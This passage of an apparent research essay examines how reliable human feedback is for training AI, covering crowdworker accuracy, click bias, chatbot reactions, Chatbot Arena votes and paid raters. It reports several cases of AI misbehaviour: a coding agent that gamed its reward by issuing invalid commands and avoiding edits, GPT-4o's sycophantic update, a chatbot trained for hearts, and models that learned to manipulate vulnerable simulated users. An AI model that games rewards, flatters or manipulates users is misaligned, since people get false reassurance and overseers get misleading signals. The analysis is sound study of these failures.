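Offering a bonus had no meaningful effect. Workers offered it corrected slightly more figures but were no more accurate. The bonus was £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, and only one in ten workers would get it, so the incentive to try harder was small. Beck and colleagues also suggest that the workers may already have been doing their best. The result is therefore poor evidence about what a larger or more attainable reward would do.

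Time spent was a poor guide to accuracy. The correlation between the two was below 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Workers spent an average of 55 seconds both on the tables they got right and on those they got wrong. After the researchers divided workers into four groups by total time and adjusted for their other characteristics, slower workers were somewhat more accurate. They accepted fewer wrong figures but also rejected more right ones. A slow worker may be careful, confused or away from the keyboard, so it is hard to judge a single label by how long it took.

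The kind of error mattered far more than the two-point difference between typing and not typing. Workers caught 82% of figures with a mistyped digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. One table had a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and just 21% of workers judged it correctly. Workers who clicked without reading would have done about equally well on easy and hard errors, so the gaps suggest that most workers were paying attention.

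Workers' opinions of AI also affected their answers. Some of the workers had filled in a survey about AI and automation a week before the task. Those with a more favorable view accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate, while skeptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Seeing three correct or three wrong figures at the start had no measurable effect. So even on a task with correct answers, people can err in the same direction for reasons that have little to do with effort, and a pool of workers who like AI will tend to approve too much of its output.

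### When people have to answer

People in these experiments could save work by choosing a particular answer. In other settings, skipping the question would be easiest, but online surveys often require an answer to avoid gaps in the data. Someone who does not want to answer must then make something up or quit.

*Forced‐response in online surveys* (Stieger, Reips and Voracek, 2007) compared optional and required answers in a survey on the student server of the University of Vienna. Requiring answers substantially increased the number of people who dropped out, and it affected men and women differently. This changed the mix of people who remained, which can bias the overall result even if each of them answers honestly.

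In an experiment described in *The Impact of Forced Answering and Reactance on Answering Behavior*, Sischka, Décieux and Mergener (2020) also found that respondents who had to answer every question dropped out more often and gave shorter answers to open-ended questions. These respondents reported more reactance, the irritation people feel when someone restricts their freedom. The researchers attribute both effects partly to it.

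There is less evidence that people who stay give false answers. In slides from a conference talk, Decieux and Mergener (2017) list more faking among the harms of forced answers, but they estimate that forcing raised the odds of a fake answer by only about 3% overall. Sischka (2017), in *The influence of Forced Answering on response behavior in Online Surveys*, reports more faking and more satisficing, but in a convenience sample of students.

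These results may not apply directly to a chatbot that makes its user choose between two answers. A user who leaves a conversation can lose an hour's work, whereas a respondent loses nothing by closing a survey. Chatbot users therefore have more reason to stay and click on something, so forcing an answer may cause fewer dropouts but more careless labels than it does in surveys.

Other gates fall in between. Google Consumer Surveys let people read an online article after answering a survey question, and some universities withhold grades until students have evaluated their courses. A reader can give up the article much more easily than a student can give up the grades. If every answer opens the gate equally fast, motivated misreporting doesn't favor any answer, but people can still take shortcuts, such as clicking the first option or giving a teacher the same mark on every item. On a course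 evaluation, habitually giving top marks on every item would make teaching look better than students think it is.

Comparing the totals from such a survey with those of a conventional poll only partly tests whether readers answered carefully. Suppose half the readers click at random on a yes/no question. If the public is evenly split, the survey will still show 50% for each side and look accurate. If 90% of the public would say yes, it will show 70% yes. A close match is stronger evidence of care when opinion is lopsided, but even then it doesn't show which answers were careless.

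Some labelers have little freedom to refuse the work. Prisoners in Finland, for example, have labeled data for AI companies. In the survey experiments, people who resented having to answer were more likely to quit. If someone can't easily leave, the same resentment could affect their labels instead, though a prisoner might equally welcome the work and do it carefully. To find out, an employer would have to compare the prisoners' labels with known answers and with the work of people who were free to quit.

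## What can be learned from clicks and other traces left while people do something else?

Developers collect implicit feedback by observing what people do anyway, such as which search result they open, whether they repeat a request to a chatbot, and how much of a suggested piece of code they keep. People have no follow-up questions to avoid and no labeling step to click through before they can continue.

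But people also save effort on their own tasks, which affects the traces they leave. They tend to choose from whatever they notice first and stop when they find something good enough. They also like answers that are pleasant to read, whether or not they are right. Because many people share these habits, a developer who treats their behavior as a judgment of quality will often pick up errors that lean in the same direction.

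### Clicks on search results

Researchers learned much of this from web search, where every click on a result looks like a vote for it. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of Cornell University students as they did ten search tasks on Google, such as finding the homepage of Michael Jordan, the statistician. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked on the first far more often.

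This could simply mean that Google had put the better result first. To find out, the researchers asked other people to rank the results by how promising they looked, then examined searches in which a student had clicked on exactly one of the top two. Students chose the first result 19 times out of 20 when the judges preferred it, and still chose it 5 times out of 7 when the judges preferred the second. For another group of students, the researchers secretly swapped the top two results. When the judges preferred the lower one, these students still clicked on the upper one 10 times out of 17. Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias, because people seem to assume that the search engine has put the best result on top.

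A third group saw Google's results in reverse order, and none of the students suspected anything. The average position of their clicks moved down from 2.66 to 4.03, and they looked at more results. Reversing the list would have made no difference if they had clicked by position alone, so clicks do depend on quality. But the students also accepted worse results. Among clicks on the top five positions, the results they chose had an average rank of 3.27 from the judges, compared with 2.67 in the other groups. The groups were tiny, with usable eye recordings from only five or six students each, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

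Joachims and colleagues concluded that clicks can help show which of two pages is better, but not whether a page is good. People mostly read search results from top to bottom, so someone who clicks on the third result has probably seen the second and passed it over. Treating each such click as a preference for the clicked result over the skipped one matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time, while two judges matched each other 89.5% of the time. Swapping results or reversing their order did not significantly change the accuracy.

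This rule works because it only counts clicks that go against the order on the screen, but it can never confirm that a higher result deserves its place. The researchers also tried assuming that a clicked result is better than the one just below it. That rule looked accurate on Google's normal pages, but someone who blindly clicked the first result every time would have scored 62.4%, because Google's order was usually right. A signal can therefore seem to measure quality when it mostly repeats what the system already does.

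### Correcting for the chance of being seen

Another remedy is to keep every click but give more weight to clicks on things that fewer people saw. Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting. Suppose 1,000 people run the same search, which lists page A first and page B second. Of these people, 90% look at A and 45% look at B. Of those who look at A, 20% click on it, and of those who look at B, 30% click on it.

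| | Page A (first) | Page B (second) |
|---|---:|---:|
| People who look | 900 | 450 |
| Clicks | 180 | 135 |
| Weight of each click | 1/0.90 = 1.11 | 1/0.45 = 2.22 |
| Weighted clicks | 200 | 300 |

Page A has more raw clicks, but page B has more once each click is divided by the chance that a person saw the page. The weighted totals are the clicks each page would have received if everyone had seen both.

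A search engine can't track everyone's eyes, but it can measure the effect of position by moving pages around at random. If A gets 180 clicks in first place and 90 in second, first place doubles the clicks, and that ratio is enough to compare the two pages. The correction becomes unreliable when a page is unlikely to be seen. If only 1 person in 100 sees a page, each click on it counts as 100, and a few stray clicks can outweigh everything else. Weighting can't help at all if nobody sees the page, because there are no clicks to weight.

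People also click higher results because they trust the ranking, which is called trust bias. The Cornell students looked at the top two results about equally often, so weights based only on looking would have left most of the first result's advantage in place. Moving pages between positions captures trust as well because it measures clicks directly, but a single ratio is correct only if trust increases clicks on good and bad pages in the same proportion.

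The method is harder to apply to chatbots, which usually show one answer at a time. Position then matters less than whether the user reacts at all, which depends on what they thought of the answer. To correct for this, a developer would need to know how often satisfied users say nothing, but the logs don't show which silent users were satisfied.

### What users leave behind in a chat

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. Hearts are concentrated in conversations involving companionship, recommendations and personal writing. People often use them to end a conversation warmly, so a heart may mean thanks or goodbye as much as approval of the answer.

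The researchers chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts better predicted which users would return. Users whose share of first-day messages with hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. But people who enjoy chatbots may both give more hearts and return more often. A user can also return to a chatbot that gives them bad advice.

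Users react more often in what they write next. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of messages, the user tried again with added detail or feedback. Another 4.8% repeated the request unchanged, and 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) sorted 10,000 follow-up messages from the same collection and found that 17% were negative, 1% were positive and 82% had no clear feedback. Excluding first messages, retries with added detail or feedback make up 36% of Jin and colleagues' messages, about twice the negative share in *WildReward*. Much of the gap probably arises because Jin and colleagues count added detail as feedback.

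A follow-up message is often doubtful evidence that the first answer was bad. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The first recipe may have been excellent. They had an AI model check real feedback for anything that would apply to every user asking the same question, and just under half of the feedback contained something that did. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which describes a way to adapt a model to one user, adds that a follow-up may move the task forward instead of correcting the answer, and that users change their goals.

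Other traces are just as ambiguous. Someone who regenerates an answer may dislike it or may want several versions to choose from. Copying text suggests the user has a use for it, but they may be pasting it into a search engine to check it. Someone who only needed a date has no reason to copy anything. A draft that the user edits heavily may have helped more than one they abandoned unedited.

Few people praise a chatbot, and their praise can also be misleading. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In examples they read, users praised the chatbot for going along with requests it should have refused, sometimes to encourage it to continue. They also labeled 109 conversations by hand and found that an AI classifier, GPT-4o-mini, caught only 36% of the feedback they had marked. Newer models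 probably do better, but some error in these datasets comes from the software that classifies the feedback.

### Learning from complaints

The case for using this material is still strong. Users bring real problems and know what they wanted, whereas a paid rater often has to guess. Users also far outnumber raters, so their data has a variety that a small team of raters can't supply, however careful they are. Jin and colleagues found that training on conversations from 1,268 people worked better than training on a similar amount of data from ten people, and Peng and colleagues also got better reward models with data from more users.

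Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models on users' follow-up messages without asking anyone to label them. For each past answer, their method compares how likely the model was to write each word with how likely it would have been if it had already read the user's next message. Training encourages the words that the message makes more likely and discourages those it makes less likely. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. The complaint makes the words after "yes" less likely, so training discourages them.

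The researchers used about 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-4B's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 37.9 to 46.1, and the larger Qwen3-8B's score rose from 49.3 to 51.9. Qwen3-4B's score on a set of hard math and coding problems fell from 9.0 to 7.8, but most other scores held steady or improved.

Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite answers that users had objected to, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. Its win rate against ChatGPT's original answers, as scored by an AI judge, rose from 32.5% to 52.0%. A version that rewrote answers without seeing the feedback reached 46.3%, so the users' comments account for only about 6 of the 20 points. Filtering mattered more, since the gain was 2.5 points instead of 23.4 without a reward model to screen out bad rewrites. Reward models of this kind usually learn from deliberate preference comparisons, so this result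 depended partly on labels that people had been asked to give.

Peng and colleagues trained a reward model, WildReward, on 186,000 user reactions. It scored below most established reward models on one common test. On the hardest part of another, which checks whether length and style mislead a reward model, it scored 69.7%, the highest of the models compared, and the next best scored 62.8%. The researchers suggest that real users complain about long, wrong answers. If so, their reactions would help offset the bias of raters who mistake length for thoroughness.

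The same dataset also shows how much harm a few errors in the same direction can do. Users often complain when a chatbot refuses a request, even if it was right to refuse. Peng and colleagues found about 572 such complaints and corrected their labels, which changed 0.3% of the data. A smaller version of WildReward preferred a proper refusal in 90.4% of test cases with the correction, compared with 28.5% without it. However, the correction also reduced the share of harmless requests on which the model preferred a helpful answer from 97% to 72%.

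Researchers disagree about how much complaints help in general. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite answers with or without the user's complaint, then trained two weaker models on the results. Including the complaint raised scores in three of four comparisons on a set of short questions, but lowered them in all four on longer, more complex ones. They suggest scores may have fallen because the models learned to guess at unspoken wishes and followed explicit instructions less closely.

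Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the feedback works and the usual way of judging it is flawed. They planted errors in good answers, such as changing a command that deletes inactive accounts into one that deletes every account. A small model fixed 78% of these errors with feedback and 43% without it. For complaints from real conversations, it fixed 53% with feedback and 26% without. But when only the rewrite made with feedback fixed the real complaint, an AI judge preferred that rewrite 54% of the time. When a larger model wrote the rewrites, the judge preferred the one that fixed the complaint 34% of the time.

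The results with planted errors are convincing evidence that users' comments can give a model information it would otherwise miss. The results from real conversations are weaker evidence. A new answer counted as "fixed" if it did what the user had asked, which is easier for a model that has read the request. The automatic check also agreed with human reviewers only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement). The experiment tested revised answers, not models trained on them, so it doesn't show whether training on complaints improves answers to other people's questions.

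### Training for hearts

Users can explain what went wrong in a complaint, but a heart shows only that they liked something. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which would get a heart. Its average scores for ten past versions of Meta's chatbot correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts each version had received from users. But the researchers found that the model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

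They then trained three versions of the chatbot, all with rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (0.3), and with the heart reward weighted 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the 0.1 weight increased hearts by 9.7% and the 0.3 weight by 28%. On a base rate of 0.1%, the larger increase is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages.

The change affected far more messages than that. The chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% at the highest setting, where the chatbot sometimes repeatedly said goodbye to someone who was still talking. Training had encouraged this habit because messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as others to get a heart. Scores from the separate helpfulness reward model fell by 4% at the middle setting and 16% at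 the highest. Length barely changed, so checking for longer answers would not have revealed the problem.

### ChatGPT's April 2025 update

The best-known case of user approval going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, two days after the release, the company had decided the behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

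In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its second, it said the update had included a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift toward flattery. It also saw memory make flattery worse in some cases.

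The episode therefore cannot be attributed simply to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and did not publish results for the update with those ratings removed. The ratings are still a plausible contributor, because people rate an answer when they read it, before trying its advice, and agreement feels good at that moment.

OpenAI's checks had the same weakness. The update did well in a trial with a small number of users, but if users reward flattery in training, they are likely to reward it in a trial too. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the positive numbers.

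Afterwards it promised to add such tests, to let concerns about behavior block a release even when the numbers look good, and to offer some updates first to volunteers who want to give feedback. It also said it would change how it collects and uses feedback so that users' long-term satisfaction counts heavily. That addresses the right problem, but long-term satisfaction is harder to measure. Han and colleagues warn that slow signals, such as whether a user returns, can be much harder to predict from individual answers.

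### When users can't tell what they got

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from users simulated by other language models. The trained models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to target them and behaved well with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the result shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation but doesn't measure how often it does so in practice. The later episodes at Meta and OpenAI were milder examples involving real people.

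Researchers have also used simulated users to study how politeness can hide failure. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small language models carry out tasks by day and train each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. In some runs, the judge was a separate model that read only the user's request and reaction. An early version of this judge mistook thanks for success when a simulated shopper was politely giving up. Three of the five runs that used it collapsed after the first night's training.

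A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to the results of training on true outcomes, though performance later declined. But when Kongsilp moved to customer-service tasks, where the customer could not see whether the agent had done what they asked, 80% of the attempts accepted for training were failures that the customer had thanked the agent for. The judge had read the customers correctly, but the customers were wrong about what had happened, so a more careful reading of their words could not have fixed the problem.

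### Accepted code and kept code

Programmers often find out whether an answer worked, because bad code tends to fail. Coding tools can record whether a programmer accepts a suggestion and whether the code is still there later.

Whether a programmer accepts a code suggestion is, on its own, a weak signal of how much it helped. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) reports that accepted suggestions came disproportionately from developers and projects that had accepted many before, so acceptance partly reflects habit. A tool can also easily raise its acceptance rate without helping programmers more. Suppose one tool suggests a closing bracket ten times and the programmer accepts nine, while another suggests a 200-character function ten times and the programmer accepts three. The first tool has a 90% acceptance rate but saves nine keystrokes, whereas the second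 has a 30% rate and saves up to 600.

GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the company originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate for suggestions from Copilot, its coding assistant, then realized that this could favor many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how many accepted characters stay in the code, and says a newer model increased that number by 20%. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) similarly found in a live test that filtering out weak suggestions raised the acceptance rate but reduced the share of code that the tool completed.

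Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that, in a live comparison, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. They argue that users are harder to fool when they are trying to get something done. Users probably notice code that won't run more readily than they notice flattery.

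Even so, Composer learned two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the agent learned to issue them deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting such commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Occasional questions are useful, and a user may just answer one and carry on, so a single exchange may not look like a failure. Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring how often the agent edited code, and changed the reward to stop that rate from falling.

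## How careful are preference votes given in a hurry?

Clicks and edits take no extra effort, but a preference comparison requires people to read two answers and choose one. How carefully they do this probably depends on what they were trying to do when asked. ChatGPT users want to continue their task, visitors to the website Chatbot Arena want to try AI models for free, and paid raters want to earn money within a time allowance.

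### ChatGPT's two-answer prompt

In 2023, ChatGPT prompted users who regenerated an answer to rate the new one as better, worse or the same. By May 2024, it also sometimes showed two answers side by side and prompted users to choose the one they preferred, according to *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024). This newer prompt appears when the user hasn't asked for a second answer, and complaints on OpenAI's forum suggest that it has no button for "the same".

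Many people seem willing to give feedback. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. About 63% had compared a regenerated answer with the original, and nearly half of those reported doing so at least half the times they used ChatGPT. Among people who had written comments, the most common main reason was to contribute to AI development. But the researchers sought out people who had given feedback, so the survey probably overstates the average user's willingness. It also couldn't show whether anyone had read both answers. Almost everyone who had used the feedback buttons found them easy to use, but this ease also lets people click without reading.

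A confusing or faulty interface can undermine a vote, as haste can. Young, in *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, mostly blames the layout. On an iPad, the two panes cut off the edges of the text, so reading both answers means scrolling sideways repeatedly. Young wants to help improve ChatGPT and has sent OpenAI detailed feedback before, yet still sometimes picks at random. The user who posted *Recent messages gone after the "i prefer this response"* got impatient while scrolling through a strange answer that repeated the start of their conversation, and clicked on it "for fun". The later messages then disappeared. In *Enhancing ChatGPT Feedback Accuracy*, a user describes having to rate a second reply against a first one that had failed to load, which nobody could do properly.

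A later version of the prompt begins "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT", according to *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*. This fits OpenAI's account that it uses side-by-side preferences to test new models before release. Random clicks in such a test would understate a better model's improvement.

### Chatbot Arena

Much more is known about the votes on Chatbot Arena, because the researchers who ran it published large amounts of its data. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe how it works in *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types any question and gets answers from two anonymous models. The visitor can continue the conversation or vote for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The website reveals the models' names only after the vote. It uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn everyone's votes into a public ranking. By January 2024, about 90,000 people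 had cast some 240,000 votes.

Visitors to Arena can use dozens of models for free, including some that normally cost money. They can read the answers without voting, so someone who only wanted an answer can simply leave. Anyone who wants to know which models they were talking to has to vote first, but clicking any of the four buttons reveals the names. This vote is easier to skip than a prompt in the middle of a task. Chiang and colleagues expect most of the people who stay to be hobbyists and researchers who are eager to test new models. They probably read more carefully than a ChatGPT user who is trying to fix a bug, so results from Arena may make hurried votes look better than they are elsewhere.

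People voting on Arena also often choose not to pick a winner. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed a public log of about 1.8 million votes. More than a third of the votes favored neither answer, with 18.7% for a tie and 17.0% for "both are bad". If a prompt offers only the two answers, these people have to record a preference they don't have or, if allowed, skip it. The share could well be higher when both answers come from similar versions of the same model.

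### Paid raters on the clock

Large numbers of paid raters do this work. Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors, according to an estimate in The Nation (2025). The workers who train systems such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026).

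Annotators often work under time limits. In 2023, raters checking answers from Bard, as Gemini was then called, sometimes had as little as three minutes, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarized in Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*. In September 2025, The Guardian's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* described a worker who reviewed Gemini's output and had to complete dozens of tasks a day, with roughly ten minutes for each.

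How much time a rater needs depends on the task. Reading two 300-word answers takes about two and a half minutes, so a rater with a three-minute limit has about 30 seconds left to check facts and decide. Ten minutes is plenty for a short comparison, but may be too little for a long answer on a subject the rater doesn't know.

Workers often find the limits too tight. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is based on a survey of 160 US data workers by a union group and the advocacy organization TechEquity. More than half of those given an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. And 87% regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for, a problem more time would only partly fix. The union campaigns for better conditions and the sample is small, so these percentages may be too high for the workforce as a whole,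 but the newspaper reports describe the same pressure.

Pay can add to the pressure to hurry. The workers in the survey earned a median of $15 an hour, and only 30% were paid for time when no tasks were available. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes a job advertisement in which Outlier, a platform for AI training work, warns that "lower rates may apply" in "project overtime phases". If this refers to work beyond a task's time allowance, raters who take longer to read earn less for the extra minutes.

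Some raters use AI to finish their work faster. Several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for doing so, according to an investigation by the news site 404 Media described by Schwartz (2026) in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*. It's unclear how common this is or what kinds of tasks were involved. But if many raters hand their comparisons to the same model, their labels will share its mistakes.

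These accounts are good evidence that raters are under pressure, but they don't measure how accurate the labels are. It's also not always clear how the labels are used. A Google spokesperson, quoted by Android Authority, said that ratings don't directly affect the company's algorithms but in aggregate help it measure how well its systems are working. If so, hurried ratings may distort Google's view of its models more than they change the models themselves.

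### Do voters agree with people who check the facts?

Chiang and colleagues tested the quality of Arena votes by asking experts, graduate students at Berkeley, to judge some of the same answers. They randomly selected 160 battles in which GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models, faced Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts did not know which model had written which answer, and they used search engines to check facts. Each comparison took three to five minutes. An average pair of Arena answers takes less than two minutes to read, so the experts spent a good part of their time checking.

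The voters agreed with the experts in 72% to 83% of cases, while the experts agreed with each other in 79% and 90%. Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality. They attribute most of the gap to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

However, judges could agree often by chance because GPT-4-Turbo usually won. Arena voters preferred it to Llama-2-13B 81.2% of the time, and the first expert did so 89.4% of the time. Two judges who chose it at those rates, but independently of each other, would agree 75% of the time (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106). The right-hand column below gives this figure for each pair of judges. The calculation is rough because it assumes every battle had a winner.

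| Opponent of GPT-4-Turbo | Who is compared | Agreement | Expected from win rates alone |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-13B | Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% |
| Llama-2-13B | Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% |
| Llama-2-13B | The two experts | 89.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and expert 2 | 83.1% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | The two experts | 79.4% | 76% |

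In one case the voters did no better than the win rates alone would predict, and in the other three they did 5 to 12 points better. With so few battles, chance could easily move any of these figures by several points. The votes clearly identified the stronger model overall, but they are much weaker evidence about which of two particular answers was better, and a reward model has to learn from those individual comparisons.

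The same data allow a rough estimate of how many votes could have been random. GPT-4-Turbo won less often with voters than with experts, as it would if some voters had clicked without reading. If all the other voters had voted like the experts, random clicks would need to make up about 18% of the votes in its matchup with Llama-2-13B and 27% in its matchup with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The true share is probably lower, because voters who read both answers but missed a factual error would also reduce GPT-4-Turbo's win rate. These weak satisficers may miss some kinds of error more often than others.

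### What random votes do to a ranking

In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) simulated what would happen if some Arena voters didn't care. They took 55,000 real votes on 64 models, treated them as correct, and replaced a share with random votes. They then recalculated the ranking and looked at three models.

Replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved Llama-2-13b-chat up from 39th to 34th and Mistral-7b-instruct down from 36th to 41st, while Llama-2-7b-chat stayed at 21st. Replacing 1% moved Mistral two places and left the other two models where they were.

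The two models that moved went in opposite directions, as random error would produce. Llama-2-13b-chat dropped two places with 5% random votes before rising five with 10%. Random votes change ranks mainly where models are close and votes are few. The three models together appeared in less than 10% of the battles. With many more votes for each, the same share of random votes should change their ranks less.

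Zhao and colleagues also simulated votes that all favored one model. When these made up 10% of the votes, the favored model rose at least four places, whichever of the three models it was. The researchers were studying deliberate cheating, but any shared habit that favored one model would have a similar effect.

The researchers chose the 10% figure for the simulation and did not measure it. When they wrote the paper, no study had described what typical Arena voters want or how those voters behave, so the researchers could not estimate how many votes were careless. A few votes may not come from people. In October 2024, the researchers used a program to submit 100 questions and vote on the answers, and it got past the website's bot checks, including reCAPTCHA. The program voted for a tie each time to avoid distorting the ranking.

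A vote against the majority is poor evidence of carelessness on open-ended questions, because careful people also disagree. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to rate answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. The students were enthusiastic, had clear instructions, and could take as long as they liked, but their agreement was low, with kappa values between −0.12 and 0.27, where 0 is chance level. Identifying attentive voters on such questions therefore requires other methods.

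### One greeting, three scores

Another approach is to check whether people agree with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for annotators who had rated the same or very similar material more than once. These annotators gave ratings on a scale up to 100 instead of choosing between two answers, so the results apply only indirectly to preference comparisons.

In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers, one annotator rated the same exchange three times, giving it 10, then 50, then 100. In the exchange, the user had written "Hello" and the chatbot had offered to help. Across the dataset, the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the repeated or nearly identical pairs.

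The researchers examined 44 such cases in which the exchange was identical. They judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 of them, including the greeting. In another 14, the annotator seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot, for example by giving 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model. They attributed only four to problems with how the annotator did the task. In one of these, the annotator gave 47 and then 1 to an answer that merely repeated the question, and had probably not read it properly the first time.

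This breakdown is less certain than the scores themselves, because the researchers inferred each cause from the content and the size of the gap without knowing what the annotator was thinking. Someone with no opinion about a greeting might give it three different scores, but so might someone clicking anywhere on the scale to get to the next item.

The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful chatbot requests are. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. When two requests meant the same thing, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

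Annotators who were less consistent than the median also rated requests as 13 points less harmful, on average, than those who were more consistent. If the inconsistent ratings had been random noise around the same average, the two groups should have had similar averages. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests.

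But an annotator can be consistent without being careful, for example by marking every request as 95 without reading any of them. On a scale that stops at 100, people who rate everything near the top also have less room to contradict themselves. This could account for some of the 13-point difference, in which case removing inconsistent annotators would also remove some careful people with more moderate views. Ghafouri and colleagues do not know which verdicts are right, and say it remains to be seen whether such filtering produces better reward models.

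They also argue that inattention alone does not explain the inconsistencies, which remained among people who had passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items. The inconsistencies also depended on the wording and the type of content, whereas people who weren't reading would be inconsistent about everything. Neither demographics nor the psychological and behavioral measures they tested did much to explain who was inconsistent, so the problem is not confined to an obvious group of bad annotators.

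This is a good argument that inattention doesn't explain everything, but it doesn't rule out low effort on particular items. The same person may read an attention check carefully because failing it has consequences, then rush through a greeting that seems pointless to rate. Satisficing theory predicts this variation between tasks.

### When voters become harder to please

People's votes can also change because their standards change. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. For a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both years to compare, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

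Harder questions don't seem to explain the rise, which was almost as large after the researchers adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the questions. It also appeared when they compared the same voter's earlier and later votes, although they could identify voters only by internet address, which several people may share. People who cast their first recorded vote in 2024 also judged the same models more harshly than people who had started in 2023, probably because the newer voters had already used better AI elsewhere.

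Across the website, voters' higher standards roughly canceled out the progress in AI. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to beat one from May 2023 about 78% of the time, yet the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 19.4% to 20.6% over the period.

The rise in "both are bad" votes does not look like carelessness. If more people had started clicking at random, the stronger model in each pair would have won a share closer to half of the votes that picked a winner. That share did fall in the first few months, when there were few votes and few models. But in 2024, which supplied 92% of the votes, it stayed at around 66.5% while "both are bad" kept rising. Ties did not become more common, which suggests that voters weren't choosing "both are bad" just to reveal the models' names quickly, since "tie" would have worked just as well.

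There is no sign that Arena voters became less attentive during 2024. They may have been inattentive throughout, though, because a steady share of random clicks would also produce a flat line.

The change in users' standards matters most for labels that judge one answer by itself, such as a thumbs-down. A developer who combines ratings from different years may conclude that a model has become worse when only its users' standards have changed. ChatGPT's prompt avoids most of this problem by asking users to choose the better of two answers. But if the prompt has no "both are bad" button, the developer can't tell when users have started to find both answers unacceptable.

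### The missing experiment

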